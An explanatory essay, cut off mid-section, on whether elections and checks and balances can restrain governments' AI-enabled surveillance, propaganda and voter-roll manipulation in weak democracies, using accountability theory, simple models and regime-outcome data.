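# Can elections and checks and balances restrain AI-enabled power in weak democracies?

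## What elections and checks do, and what weak institutions are

Elections and checks and balances are the two usual means of limiting a government. Elections let citizens remove the people in charge. Checks let courts, legislatures, auditors and other public bodies stop or punish unlawful acts between elections. In many states these institutions are weak, meaning that they exist in law but the government can easily capture, bypass or ignore them. Governments in these states can now buy AI systems that recognise faces, produce campaign material and rank people by the threat they supposedly pose. AI-enabled power is the added ability that AI systems give a ruler or small group to watch, persuade, punish or govern people. The question is whether elections and checks that are already weak can restrain a government with this power.

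Suppose a government won its last election narrowly and could lose the next one. Its interior ministry buys face recognition for the capital's street cameras, and the ruling party pays a contractor for thousands of AI-written posts and synthetic videos. Parliament could refuse the money, an audit office could find that the ministry never held a tender, a court could order the police to delete the images, and a newspaper could print the contract. If all of that failed, voters could remove the government at the next election. Now suppose that the ruling party's members pass whatever budget the president sends them, an old friend of his runs the audit office, the newspaper depends on state advertising, and the election is three years away. The same remedies still exist in law, but the ministry keeps using face recognition.

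### Who can hold a government to account

Political scientists sort these remedies by who applies them. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova 2020) defines accountability as de facto constraints on a government's use of political power, meaning that others can make it justify its actions and can impose sanctions. Vertical accountability is control of rulers by citizens, mainly through elections, as when voters turn out the government that bought the cameras. Horizontal accountability is control of the executive by other state bodies, such as the court that orders the police to delete the images. Diagonal accountability is control by media, civil society and protest, such as the newspaper that has the contract.

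These forms of accountability don't substitute for one another very well. Lührmann and colleagues distinguish answerability (getting information and reasons out of a government) from enforcement (rewarding or punishing it). A journalist can expose a secret surveillance contract but can't cancel it or fine anyone over it. Voters can punish a government, but only if somebody has told them what happened. Pressure from outside the state is called "diagonal" because it works when it reaches a voter, a judge or a legislator who can act on it.

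Watchdogs inside the state have a similar problem. O'Donnell (1998) argues in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies* that horizontal accountability requires agencies that are "legally empowered" and "factually willing and able" to act against other parts of the state. In weak democracies, these agencies usually have the legal power but lack the will or the ability. O'Donnell adds that they can rarely do much alone. An auditor's findings may move public opinion, but the outcome of a major case normally depends on the courts, or on a legislature prepared to impeach. If that is right, a government may need to capture only the high court, where the serious cases end up, rather than every watchdog.

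V-Dem's *Political Accountability*, a policy brief from the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg, reports that countries tend to reach high levels of vertical accountability before high levels of the other two kinds, horizontal and diagonal. This partly explains why so many states have real elections but auditors with little power. The order can vary by country. In South Africa, according to Lührmann and colleagues' scores, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984 with reforms from above, and diagonal accountability in 1990 after the release of political prisoners. Vertical accountability reached higher levels only after the 1994 elections.

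Elections and checks can also weaken separately. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's latest yearly report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), estimates that legislative constraints on the executive in the United States lost a third of their value in 2025, while the electoral parts of its democracy held steady. Between 2015 and 2025, government censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries, the ability of legislatures to investigate the executive declined in 31, and the autonomy of election commissions declined in 28. Diagonal restraints, such as a free press, are therefore eroding in the most countries, and the report describes freedom of expression as often the first to decline. A ruler who starts using AI propaganda is frequently doing so in a country where the media have already lost much of their independence.

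### Elections that are real but unfair

The regime in the example is an instance of "competitive authoritarianism," a term Levitsky and Way (2002) coined in *Elections Without Democracy* for undemocratic regimes in which the opposition can challenge incumbents and sometimes oust them. Under their definition, which the *Journal of Democracy* still quotes, people widely regard formal democratic institutions as the main way to obtain and exercise power, but incumbents break the rules so often that the regime falls below the minimum standard for a democracy. In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2010) counted 33 such regimes as of 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world.

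"Electoral autocracy" is a related term from a different research tradition, which measures political systems. V-Dem asks thousands of country experts to score political institutions, then sorts countries into four types, one of which is electoral autocracy. The figures below are for the end of 2025.

| Regime type | What defines it | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
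| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Uruguay, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% | Brazil, Kenya |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | 46% | India, Hungary, Serbia, Uganda, Venezuela |
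| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, Bangladesh |

There are 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74% of the world's people live in the autocracies. Electoral autocracy is the most common type of regime and has the most people, about 3.8 billion. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and democracy uses the older figures for 2024, which were 91 autocracies and 88 democracies.

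One country's move between categories means little on its own, because Nord and colleagues put 21 countries in a "grey zone" close to the line between democracy and autocracy. The number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. A single large country can also change the share of the world's population living in autocracies. The previous edition, as summarised by Democracy Without Borders, put that share at 72% and placed Mexico just on the democratic side of the line. The new edition places Mexico just on the autocratic side, and its roughly 130 million people probably account for most of the change in the share.

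The categories also describe countries only at a single point in time. Bangladesh counts as closed at the end of 2025, though it had a national election due in February 2026. Hungary counts as an electoral autocracy, but its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lost an election in April 2026 and left office, according to the editor's note to a Chinese translation of a later article (Levitsky and Way (2020), *新式竞争性威权政体*).

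Other projects using different methods report similar findings. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index for 2026 classes 56% of 137 countries as autocracies and finds that elections fall below minimum democratic standards in 54%, according to El Periódico's *La democracia retrocede en el mundo* (2026). International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) documents declines in the credibility of elections, the effectiveness of legislatures, press freedom and access to justice.

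Not all electoral autocracies are competitive. V-Dem classifies Russia and Rwanda as electoral autocracies, along with Hungary, but the Bertelsmann researchers, according to El Periódico, treat elections in Russia and Rwanda as symbolic exercises with a predetermined result. Such countries have little electoral restraint left for AI to damage. Whether elections and checks can restrain AI-enabled power is a more open question in electoral autocracies whose rulers can still lose, and in electoral democracies with fair voting but weak checks. O'Donnell wrote about this second group in 1998, when he thought it included nearly all of Latin America except Costa Rica, Uruguay and perhaps Chile.

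### A state that cannot act and a ruler nobody can stop

People use "weak institutions" for two conditions, and a country can have either or both. The first is a lack of capacity, where the state can't carry out its own decisions. It has no reliable record of who lives where, collects little tax, and struggles to enforce its orders in the provinces. The second is a lack of constraint, where the state may function quite well but no court, legislature or auditor can stop the executive.

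Building a state's capacity can make a lack of constraint more dangerous. O'Donnell traced this tension to the liberal tradition, in which the state must be strong enough to guarantee people's freedoms but limited enough not to invade them. In a later article in *Horizontal Accountability*, he treats it as a strict contradiction, because people want decision-making centres that are able to decide but also want protection from the power those centres build up.

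The accountability index of Lührmann and colleagues has separate indicators for an election commission's capacity and its autonomy. If a commission buys software that finds duplicate names on the voter roll, its capacity increases but its autonomy doesn't. Its autonomy determines whether it deletes only the duplicates or also a suspicious number of people in opposition districts.

AI can generally help governments both to run services and to monitor citizens. Software that matches records across ministries, for example, can find people who draw a salary for jobs they don't do as well as everyone who attended a rally. The Carnegie Endowment paper is right to list more effective governance among the possible benefits of AI, but better record matching does not make judges harder to dismiss.

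Added state capacity is also worrying because a lack of capacity has itself restrained rulers. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) gives two reasons why competitive politics survived in so many places after Western pressure for it faded. Many autocrats lack the coercive and organisational capacity to consolidate full control, and alternatives to multiparty elections lack legitimacy across the world. If AI lets a government identify opponents with fewer informers and loyal police officers, it weakens the first constraint. The second looks more robust, since people still expect to vote even when their government has better surveillance.

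How much capacity a purchase adds is uncertain. A ministry that can't keep a population register up to date will probably gain little from a system that matches faces against it.

### Three levels of AI-enabled power

The answer also depends on what "AI" means, and arguments about AI and political power often slide between three quite different things.

*Present tools* are the systems that governments and parties can use now to recognize faces and voices, generate text and video, and score people by risk. Later sections' claims about surveillance, propaganda and election manipulation are based mainly on these tools, as are the comparisons between governments that lost power and those that kept it. There is evidence about present tools, but it is often poor. For example, the Bertelsmann researchers report that digital surveillance and internet shutdowns have become routine instruments against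 critics, but digital surveillance is a much wider category than AI.

*AI workforces* would do the jobs of large numbers of officials, soldiers and workers. The Carnegie Endowment paper distinguishes generative AI, which produces content, from agentic AI, which can act autonomously toward goals. An AI workforce would be agentic AI on the scale of a ministry or an army. No government runs that way today. Two of the later arguments depend on such systems. One is that a ruler could do without the people who might refuse an order, and the other is that a government could live on income from AI instead of taxing its citizens. There is some historical evidence on how rulers behave when they depend less on their people, but the claim that AI will put them in that position is a forecast.

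Much of the literature on extreme concentration of power is about *superintelligent systems*, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar writes that many people believe leading AI projects will be able to run millions of such systems within a decade, each thinking many times faster than a human. She thinks existing checks could fail because they developed in a world that runs on human labour and where no actor is vastly more capable than the rest. She also thinks progress might be fast enough for election cycles to lose most of their influence. She presents her scenario as very stylised and names forces that push the other way, including strong competition between AI companies, easier direct democracy and greater transparency. Claims that elections might become too slow to matter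 concern AI at this level of capability, so observations about street cameras in 2026 can't settle them.

Evidence about one level is a poor guide to another. An election loss by an incumbent who has face recognition is a reason to doubt that present tools are decisive, but only a very weak reason to think voters could remove a ruler with an AI police force. Likewise, a good argument about AI police forces gives no grounds for thinking that today's cameras decide elections.

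The literature on superintelligence also doesn't fit weak democracies well. Hadshar's scenario takes place in the United States, where the government and the leading AI company sit on the same council, and much of her concern is that even powerful democratic institutions might fail. In a weak democracy, checks can fail without superintelligence. The government would also very likely rent its most capable AI from a foreign company. The company's ability to cut off access would restrain the government somewhat, but the country's citizens would not control that restraint.

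### Restraints that the government can reach

At every level, elections and checks are supposed to restrain the government's use of these tools, but the government can also use the tools on elections and checks. A surveillance system, unlike a bad road, may make the government that builds it harder to vote out.

In the example from the beginning, voters can punish the ministry for its cameras only if they know about them, and the party's synthetic videos are meant to shape what voters know. Voters also need an opposition to vote for, and cameras at rallies make it riskier to join one. A judge ruling on the system may have only the ministry's account of how it works. Courts may also come to depend on AI systems in their own work. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies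 and electoral systems.

The government may still lose. A court order is far more effective in the first month, before the police have built their database, than in the third year. AI tools also weaken some restraints much more easily than others. A police face recognition system doesn't make it easier to falsify paper ballots that officials count in front of agents from every party, though it may make the agents easier to frighten.

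## How a vote restrains a ruler

A ruler may hold back from abuses during his term because voters could punish him for them, which political scientists explain with theories of sanctioning. If he loses an election, he may leave office because refusing would be riskier, which they explain with theories of self-enforcement. Propaganda and censorship mostly affect whether voters punish abuses, while surveillance and policing mostly affect whether a defeated ruler leaves.

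### Punishing an abuse at the polls

Voters' main sanction against a ruler is to remove him at the next election. The sanctioning theory is about when that threat is large enough to change what he does in office.

A simple inequality captures most of it. A ruler gives up an abuse when

d × s × B ≥ g

where d is the chance that the abuse becomes public, s is the fall in his chance of re-election once it does, B is the value to him of another term, and g is what he gains from the abuse. The left side is what he can expect to lose.

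Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler values another term at 100, an abuse of power would gain him 10, and exposure would cut his chance of re-election by 0.3. If the chance of exposure is 0.5, his expected loss is 15, so the abuse isn't worthwhile. If he brings the press under control and halves the chance of exposure, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and the abuse becomes worthwhile. The voters are as ready to punish him as before and the ballot is still free, but they will probably never hear about the abuse. With these values, the abuse is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three.

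Exposure can't deter a ruler in his last permitted term, because B is zero. The economist Robert Barro noticed in 1973 that this problem can spread to earlier terms. If voters expect the last term to be bad, they won't grant it, so the ruler has nothing to lose in the term before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term. One solution is a party that outlasts its leaders and disciplines them in its own interest.

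*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) develops a fuller model, in which voters can't see what the officeholder does. They see only how well off they are, which depends partly on his effort and partly on luck, such as the state of the economy. He sees the luck first and then decides how hard to work. Voters set a standard and re-elect him only if their welfare reaches it. A standard set too low lets him keep the job with little effort, while one set too high leads him to give up on re-election and take what he can before he leaves.

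In the simplest case, voters' welfare is effort multiplied by luck, luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each unit of effort lowers the officeholder's payoff by one unit. If voters use the same standard every term, the best standard is half the value he places on staying in office, up to a ceiling of 0.5. For example, if he values staying at 0.8, they should demand welfare of at least 0.4. He will meet the best standard only when luck is at least 0.5, so half the time he will make no effort and accept defeat.

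Voters can demand more of officials when office is worth more, but only up to a ceiling, above which politicians keep the extra value. Voters can demand less when officials know much that voters don't, and Ferejohn expects officials to profit more from office as this information advantage grows. A government that uses AI to learn about its citizens while keeping its own conduct secret increases that advantage.

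In Ferejohn's account, challengers matter because voters can replace the ruler with one of them. Voters ignore challengers' promises because they assume that anyone in office will pursue his own interests. A ruler who disqualifies or jails every plausible replacement therefore takes away the voters' leverage, even if he counts every vote honestly.

Voters may also use elections to pick better people, rather than to punish bad ones. Fearon, in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), weighs selection against punishment, while Ferejohn sets selection aside by assuming that all politicians have the same abilities and preferences. Selection could work on a ruler who has no fear of losing. But it needs information just as much, because voters can't tell a bad ruler from a good one if they never learn of the abuse.

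### Why a losing ruler leaves

All of this assumes that a ruler who loses an election will leave office. Fearon (2006) points out in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that no third party can make a ruler hold elections and obey the result, so he will do so only if it is in his own interest.

In an example with invented numbers, a ruler has lost an election. Staying in power is worth 100 to him, trying to stay and failing is worth −50 because he may end up in prison or exile, and leaving quietly is worth 30. If his chance of success is p, trying to stay is worth 100p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds 30 when p is above about 0.53. He leaves if he thinks his chances are worse than that.

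The threshold depends heavily on what the ruler expects after leaving office. If leaving would bring a trial and is worth 0 to him, he tries to stay whenever his chance of success is above about 0.33. If he expects a safe and honoured retirement worth 60, the threshold rises to about 0.73.

Adam Przeworski, who introduced the idea of self-enforcing democracy in 1991, compared a party's chances in an election with its chances in a fight. Fearon restates the model with two parties, either of which can try to take power permanently by force. Fighting destroys some fraction of what there is to win. A party accepts elections if its chance of winning them is at least its chance of winning the fight, reduced by that fraction.

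Suppose, again as an illustration, that the two sides are evenly matched and that a fight would destroy 20% of the prize. Each party then needs at least a 40% chance of winning an election to prefer voting to fighting, so both accept elections if each wins half of them. Now suppose AI surveillance raises the ruling party's chance of winning a fight to 80%. It then needs a 64% chance of winning an election to keep accepting them. If voters' support hasn't changed, its chance is still 50%, and it would do better to fight. AI could therefore end fair elections even if no one used it to tamper with ballots or influence voters.

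Fearon objects that if elections in this model serve only to let two armed camps take turns in power, a coin toss would work as well and cost less. His own explanation starts from the premise that people can remove a ruler only if enough of them act at the same time.

Weingast had already treated the defence of rights as a coordination problem of this kind in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. In his game, a sovereign can violate the rights of either of two groups, and they can stop him only by challenging him together. The group he leaves alone still has a reason to join in, because if it doesn't, the other group won't help it next time.

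Fearon extends the game to many citizens and drops the assumption that everyone can see what the ruler does. Each citizen knows how the government has treated him but not how it has treated others. A farmer who has lost his land can't tell whether he is one of fifty or one of five million. If small protests are also invisible to people who aren't in them, the only peaceful outcome is one in which the ruler keeps everything.

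The election calendar is public, so if the ruler cancels a vote, everyone learns of it at once and knows that everyone else has too. The result is also public, and it combines millions of private grievances into one number. Citizens can therefore agree in advance, without meeting, to protest if he cancels the vote or ignores the result. The published version, Fearon (2011), keeps the electoral calendar and known rules as the signal.

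Elections also save citizens from having to rebel. In one of Fearon's models, a single citizen or united group can't tell bad government from bad luck. Without elections, they can only make the ruler govern well by rebelling whenever times are bad. Their best average payoff is then vα²δ − c(1 − α), where v is the resources the ruler controls, α the chance that good policy shows up as good times, δ the weight people put on the next period compared with this one, and c the harm a rebellion does to them. If v is 100, α is 0.8, δ is 0.9 and c is 50, this gives 57.6 − 10 = 47.6. With an election, citizens can tell the ruler to leave, and the threat to rebel if he refuses is enough, so they get the full 57.6.

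Fearon argues that anything that obscures the signal from an election, such as subtle fraud or control of the media, weakens this restraint. If citizens disagree about whether the count was honest, they face the coordination problem again. He adds that elected rulers commonly undermine democracy in steps, each too small to serve as a signal to act.

*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) models an election purely as a public signal of the incumbent's popularity. Rulers can obey the electoral rules when people learn a great deal from the result about what others want, because citizens can then coordinate either on mass protest or on backing the incumbent after a close result. A less informative election can sometimes also lead a ruler to step down, so a contested count weakens the restraint but does not necessarily remove it.

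A more valuable office strengthens sanctioning but weakens self-enforcement, because it makes a ruler work harder to be re-elected but also makes him more willing to defy a defeat. If successful defiance were worth 200 in the illustration above, he would try it at any chance of success over 0.32. The prospect of returning to office soon has the opposite effects. It makes defeat easier to accept, but Ferejohn finds that it also gives voters less control over a party. In a weak democracy, where courts can't be relied on to enforce a defeat, the effect on whether a ruler accepts defeat is probably more important.

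### Which terms AI moves

The table shows the direction, but not the size, of the effects that the two theories imply for some uses of AI. "Holding on" means the ruler's chance of staying in power after losing a vote.

| Use of AI | What it changes | Restraint on the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds and deletes critical posts | Lowers the chance of exposure (d) | Weaker |
| Analysis of phone records to find journalists' sources | Lowers the chance of exposure (d) | Weaker |
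| Messages that excuse an abuse to the ruler's supporters | Lowers the electoral penalty (s) | Weaker |
| Synthetic videos that make people doubt real evidence | Lowers the penalty (s) and blurs the election result as a signal | Weaker |
| Face recognition at protests | Raises the chance of holding on | Weaker |
| AI workforces in the police and ministries | Raises the value of office (B) and the chance of holding on | Weaker after a defeat |
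| Citizens' searches of contracts and budgets for irregularities | Raises the chance of exposure (d) | Stronger |
| Automatic comparison of photographed result sheets | Makes the result clearer, so lowers the chance of holding on | Stronger |
| Cheap translation and drafting for small opposition parties | Raises the electoral penalty (s) | Stronger |
| Better public services | Gives voters more, but may lower the penalty for an abuse (s) | Unclear |

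Both sides can use most of these tools in some form. A program that reads thousands of procurement records works equally well for a newspaper and for a ministry that wants to know which of its suppliers give money to the opposition. Governments usually have better data, since they can compel people to hand it over. Citizens have an advantage on polling day, when the evidence is on paper in thousands of places at once and they can record it with a phone.

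Surveillance of the opposition also breaks the simple inequality's assumption that an abuse does not itself help a ruler win. Unlike ordinary corruption, which makes him richer, spying on his opponents raises his chance of re-election. If it raises that chance by e, the condition for restraint becomes (d × s − e) × B ≥ g.

In the earlier illustration, d × s was 0.15. If spying adds 0.10 to the ruler's chance of winning, the left side falls from 15 to 5, and he goes ahead with an abuse worth 10. If it adds 0.20, the left side is negative, so no value of office will deter him, and a more valuable office gives him more reason to spy. This is a reason to worry more about AI surveillance of opponents than about an equally lucrative fraud in the roads budget, even if the two are equally likely to be exposed.

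A ruler deciding whether to leave also has to rely on his own estimate of his chances, which may be wrong. A security chief who has just spent a large budget on cameras has a strong reason to tell him that they work. A ruler who believes this could defy a result and then find that the cameras don't work well enough to keep him in power. Citizens can also overestimate the surveillance system and stay at home out of fear, even when it can barely recognise anyone.

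In Fearon's model, citizens restrain the ruler because some attainable number of them can bring him down. AI workforces, if anyone builds them, could change that. If no attainable number of citizens could bring him down, the reasoning behind the model implies that the only possible outcome is for the ruler to keep everything, and a published electoral calendar would make no difference.

### Voters who forgive their own side

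Both theories depend on people turning against a ruler they otherwise like. The political scientist Milan Svolik argues that polarisation makes this much less likely. Many voters value democracy, but in a polarised country they can punish an undemocratic leader only by helping a party whose policies they detest. Some decide not to, even if they know about the abuse and disapprove of it.

In the first illustration, a fall in s represents polarisation. If exposure would cut the ruler's chance of re-election by only 0.1 instead of 0.3, his expected loss would be 10 even if the press were certain to expose him, which only just deters an abuse worth 10. If the cut were 0.08, even certain exposure would not deter him. Citizens' tools for finding abuses are most useful where many voters could still change their minds, and they can't make up for an electorate in which hardly anyone will.

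Ferejohn reached a related result without assuming any partisan feeling. If voters judge the ruler only by what he gives their own group, and he needs only a bare majority, he will rely on the groups that ask for the least. A group left out would do better to ask for slightly less than the most demanding group in the majority, which then has to lower its own demand or be replaced. Demands fall to zero, and the ruler can stay in office without giving any group anything. Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge the ruler by how the whole country has done. Nobody has to vote against their own interests, but everyone has to agree on this standard, and the ruler will try to tempt groups away from it. Targeted AI messages would make this easier, because he could offer each group a separate deal or excuse.

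Polarisation also weakens the threat of mass opposition that makes a losing ruler leave. In Weingast's game and Fearon's version of it, the threat works only if people oppose a violation even when they gain from it. If a ruler's supporters see the opposition as a greater danger than he is, he can expect many of them to stay at home or come out to support him.

Would-be autocrats seem to understand this. Levitsky and Way (2020) find that in countries where democratic institutions had been fairly strong, such as Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and the Philippines, leaders first needed large electoral majorities, which they often won with polarising populist or ethnonationalist appeals. The leaders then used those majorities to change the rules. Such changes can reduce s still further, because they can let a ruler lose votes without losing office. In Hungary, the ruling party's share of the vote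 fell from 53% to 45% in 2014, but it kept two-thirds of the seats.

Even if Svolik is right, polarised voters can still punish a ruler. A few voters switching sides can decide a close race, and a bad economy or an abuse that hurts the ruler's own supporters may persuade them to switch when an attack on the courts would not.

### What happened to 35 regimes

The best-known record comes from Levitsky and Way's book, which followed all 35 regimes that were or became competitive authoritarian between 1990 and 1995. Fourteen were in Africa, six each in the Americas, eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and three in Asia. The sample leaves out regimes that became competitive authoritarian later, such as Nigeria and Venezuela.

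Of the 35 regimes that Levitsky and Way studied, 15 had democratised by 2008, meaning that they had free and fair elections, broad civil liberties and a level playing field. In another 10, which they call unstable, the incumbent had lost power at least once but his successor had not ruled democratically. In the remaining 10, which they call stable, the incumbent or his chosen successor had stayed in power, normally for at least three terms.

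All 15 regimes that democratised had also seen a change of government, so incumbents lost power at least once in 25 of the 35 regimes, or 71%, over 18 years. This is high for regimes that tilt every election in the incumbent's favour, but it isn't a rate of defeat per election. A country where the incumbent won four times and lost once counts the same as one where he lost at the first attempt. Not all of these rulers lost at the ballot box. In Madagascar in 2002, for example, the president lost power when the army refused to put down protests over a stolen election.

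Rulers also lost power much more often than countries democratised. In 10 of the 25 countries, the new government inherited politicised courts and unfair conditions that favoured the incumbent, and used them, so voters who had removed a ruler, or helped to, got another of the same kind. This is only partly a failure for the sanctioning theory, because the successor now knows that he can lose too.

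In their 2020 article, Levitsky and Way classified the same 35 countries again. Fifteen were democracies, as in 2008, but they weren't the same fifteen. Setting the two lists side by side gives this picture:

| Position in 2008 | Regimes | Democratic in 2019 | Competitive authoritarian in 2019 | Fully authoritarian in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratised | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Unstable | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
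| Stable | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 35 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

A third of the countries that had democratised by 2008 had slipped back by 2019, and a quarter of those that hadn't were now democracies. Armenia and Malaysia became democracies after years in which their ruling parties had looked immovable. Recovery and relapse were about equally common, so neither a democratic breakthrough nor a long authoritarian spell predicted the next decade very well. The ten stable authoritarian regimes had the worst record. Three of them, Cambodia, Cameroon and Russia, were fully authoritarian in 2019, though Levitsky and Way's book dates the end of Russia's competitive period to as early as 2007.

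Of the 35 countries, 21 had democratised at some point by 2019, but six of those, including Senegal, were back under authoritarian rule that year. Ukraine and Albania had moved back and forth between democracy and authoritarian rule, and were democratic in 2019. All of this rests on two scholars' judgement of a small number of countries. They also gave new governments in places such as Armenia, Malaysia and Ukraine the benefit of the doubt, though their own earlier findings suggest that some new governments don't deserve it.

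Staffan Lindberg and others have argued that repeated multiparty elections themselves help make a country more democratic. Levitsky and Way disagree. All 35 regimes they studied held regular elections, but 20 had failed to democratise by 2008. Zimbabwe had held elections for three decades without becoming a democracy, Senegal for four and Malaysia for five. Mexico also held them for five decades before its transition to democracy.

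These cases show that elections aren't enough to restrain a ruler, but elections may still make a difference. Every country in the sample holds them, so measuring their effect would require a comparison with similar regimes that never let anyone run against the ruler.

A count of defeats also misses the cases where the sanctioning theory works, because a ruler who thinks about an abuse and decides against it leaves nothing to record. The defeats in these countries are therefore much better evidence of how often rulers failed to keep power than of how often the fear of failing made them behave.

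### Reasons to hold back other than fear of the vote

Another explanation for the pattern in the 35 regimes gives voters a smaller part. Levitsky and Way attribute most of the difference between countries to ties with the West and, where those ties were weak, to how well organised the ruling party and the state were. In 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would link aid to democratisation and human rights. The number of formal one-party states in sub-Saharan Africa fell from 29 in 1989 to none in 1994. Many rulers found that passable elections satisfied donors, so they held them but tilted everything else in their own favour.

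Fearon thinks citizens were learning to coordinate in those same years. Between 1989 and 1992, the share of the world's countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half, with 31 transitions, 18 of them outside eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He thinks it very unlikely that so many countries crossed some threshold of income or equality at the same moment, and much more likely that people who saw a crowd defeat one dictator tried to defeat their own. Foreign pressure would explain the timing equally well, since both explanations predict a burst of transitions after 1989.

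Later events make it slightly easier to tell the two apart. By 2004 nearly all the competitive authoritarian regimes of the early 1990s in East-Central Europe and the Americas had democratised. As Western pressure faded, authoritarian rule returned to both regions, which suggests that fear of foreign governments had partly restrained rulers. Yet only five of the 35 regimes had become fully authoritarian by 2019. If foreign pressure had been the main reason elections stayed competitive, far more should have done so. Levitsky and Way attribute the survival of competitive politics to weak states and the lack of a legitimate alternative to elections, and these two factors probably explain many of the cases in which elections stayed competitive.

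Rulers may also obey the rules because they believe in them. Fearon doesn't deny this, but he notes that liberal thinkers since Locke have been unwilling to depend on it, partly because almost any faction in a bitter contest can persuade itself that it is right to keep the other side out of power.

Finally, a ruler's own allies may restrain him. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which citizens pose no threat of rebellion and the rich don't need to buy off the poor. Elections still emerge, because they are the best way for members of a ruling elite to share power when none of them can make binding promises. Something similar happened in Ukraine in 2018. The president declared martial law on terms that would have postponed an election, which he went on to lose, and opposition from his own allies helped force him to change those terms.

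If elites keep elections going for their own benefit, then face recognition at protests matters less than the sanctioning and self-enforcement theories imply, because the ruler's elite allies restrain him, rather than protesters. An AI system that let him govern without those allies would be more dangerous.

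## How incumbents manipulate elections, and what AI changes

A ruler who might lose an election can behave better, prepare to defy the result, or manipulate the election. AI makes some kinds of manipulation much easier and barely affects others. A government can now cast doubt on millions of people's right to vote with little effort. Falsifying a paper count in front of witnesses is about as hard as before, and the witnesses now have better tools.

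### The menu of manipulation

In *The Menu of Manipulation*, Schedler (2002) treats a democratic election as a chain of seven conditions. The offices at stake must carry real power. Opponents must be free to stand, and voters must be free to learn about them. All adults must have the vote and be able to use it without threats or bribes. Officials must count honestly and give each vote equal weight, and the winners must be able to take office and finish their terms. A gross breach of any one makes the whole election undemocratic.

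The table takes the steps of an election in order.

| Step | What governments do | Main cost to them | How others find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Disqualify, jail or split opponents | Bans are public and can unite the opposition behind a substitute | Official decisions |
| Voter roll | Strike off likely opponents, keep the dead | Mistakes also hit supporters | Comparing old and new rolls, visiting addresses |
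| Districts | Draw boundaries and write seat rules that favour the ruling party | Needs control of the law, and can backfire if opinion shifts | Comparing votes with seats |
| Campaign | Deny opponents airtime, money and meetings | Constant spending and policing | Media monitoring, arrest records |
| Casting | Threaten or pay voters, stuff ballot boxes | Thousands of helpers, any of whom may talk | Observers, implausible turnout |
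| Counting | Alter figures at polling stations or when adding them up | Party agents may hold copies of the real figures | Sample counts, copies of tally sheets |
| Announcing | Invent a total, or keep the winner out of office | Protest, and doubts among allies | Demands for results from each station |

Nic Cheeseman and Brian Klaas argue in *How to Rig an Election* (2018) that skilled autocrats do most of their rigging long before polling day, when few observers are watching, and that ballot stuffing is a method for rulers who have planned badly.

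Rulers may also swap one tactic for another. According to Schedler, Mexico's ruling party relied on fraud in the early 1980s to stop the opposition's gains. As reforms made fraud harder, the party used its access to state money and the media instead. When that access became fairer too, local bosses turned to intimidation and vote buying, mostly without effect. Schedler doesn't know whether other countries follow the same sequence. If they do, better detection of one kind of fraud will to some extent push governments towards other tactics, and an honest count will be only weak evidence that the election was fair.

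AI changes little about who may stand, because keeping an opponent off the ballot mainly takes a compliant court or commission. Presidents in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia used nationality rules written to exclude their most serious rivals. AI could help find a pretext, for example by searching a rival's tax returns and property records for violations. It could also help with decoy candidates. In St Petersburg in 2021, two men changed their names to Boris Vishnevsky and ran against an opposition politician of that name, and both closely resembled him in their official photographs.

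### How software strikes off eligible voters

Every election authority has to remove names from its roll, because voters die, move away and sometimes register twice. Software can look for duplicates within the roll or check the roll against another list. Either way, the records are full of misspellings, missing dates and old addresses, so the software misses some entries that should be removed and flags some valid ones.

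Checks for duplicate voter registrations go wrong because many people share a name. Suppose 1,000 different voters have the same common name, and their birth dates are spread evenly across 50 years. They form 499,500 pairs, and there are about 18,260 possible birth dates, so about 27 pairs would share a birth date by chance. With 10,000 such voters, about 2,700 pairs would. *One Person, One Vote* (2020), by Sharad Goel, Marc Meredith and colleagues, examined a programme that American states used to compare their rolls. One of the programme's proposed purging strategies would have removed about 300 registrations used to cast an apparently legitimate vote for every one used to vote twice.

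Discrepancy checks can flag more eligible voters than ineligible ones, because most people on a roll belong there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a roll has 10 million names and 1% of them are ineligible. The software catches 90% of the ineligible voters and wrongly flags only 2% of the eligible ones. It flags 90,000 people correctly and 198,000 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags are entitled to vote. If one in five of the wrongly flagged people can't prove their eligibility in time, because the letter never came or they were away at work, about 40,000 eligible people lose their vote.

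The errors also fall unevenly, because a program that handles one community's names badly will flag more of its members, even if nobody intended that. A government that benefits has little reason to fix the program and can truthfully say that the same rules apply to everyone. Schedler had already listed procedures that are "universal in form but systematically discriminatory in practice" among the subtler ways to take away the vote.

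### India's roll revision

In June 2025 the Election Commission of India announced a Special Intensive Revision (SIR) of the voter roll in Bihar, a state about to hold an election. It later extended the revision to most of the country in two further phases. By October 2026 it had deleted more than 130 million names, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls*.

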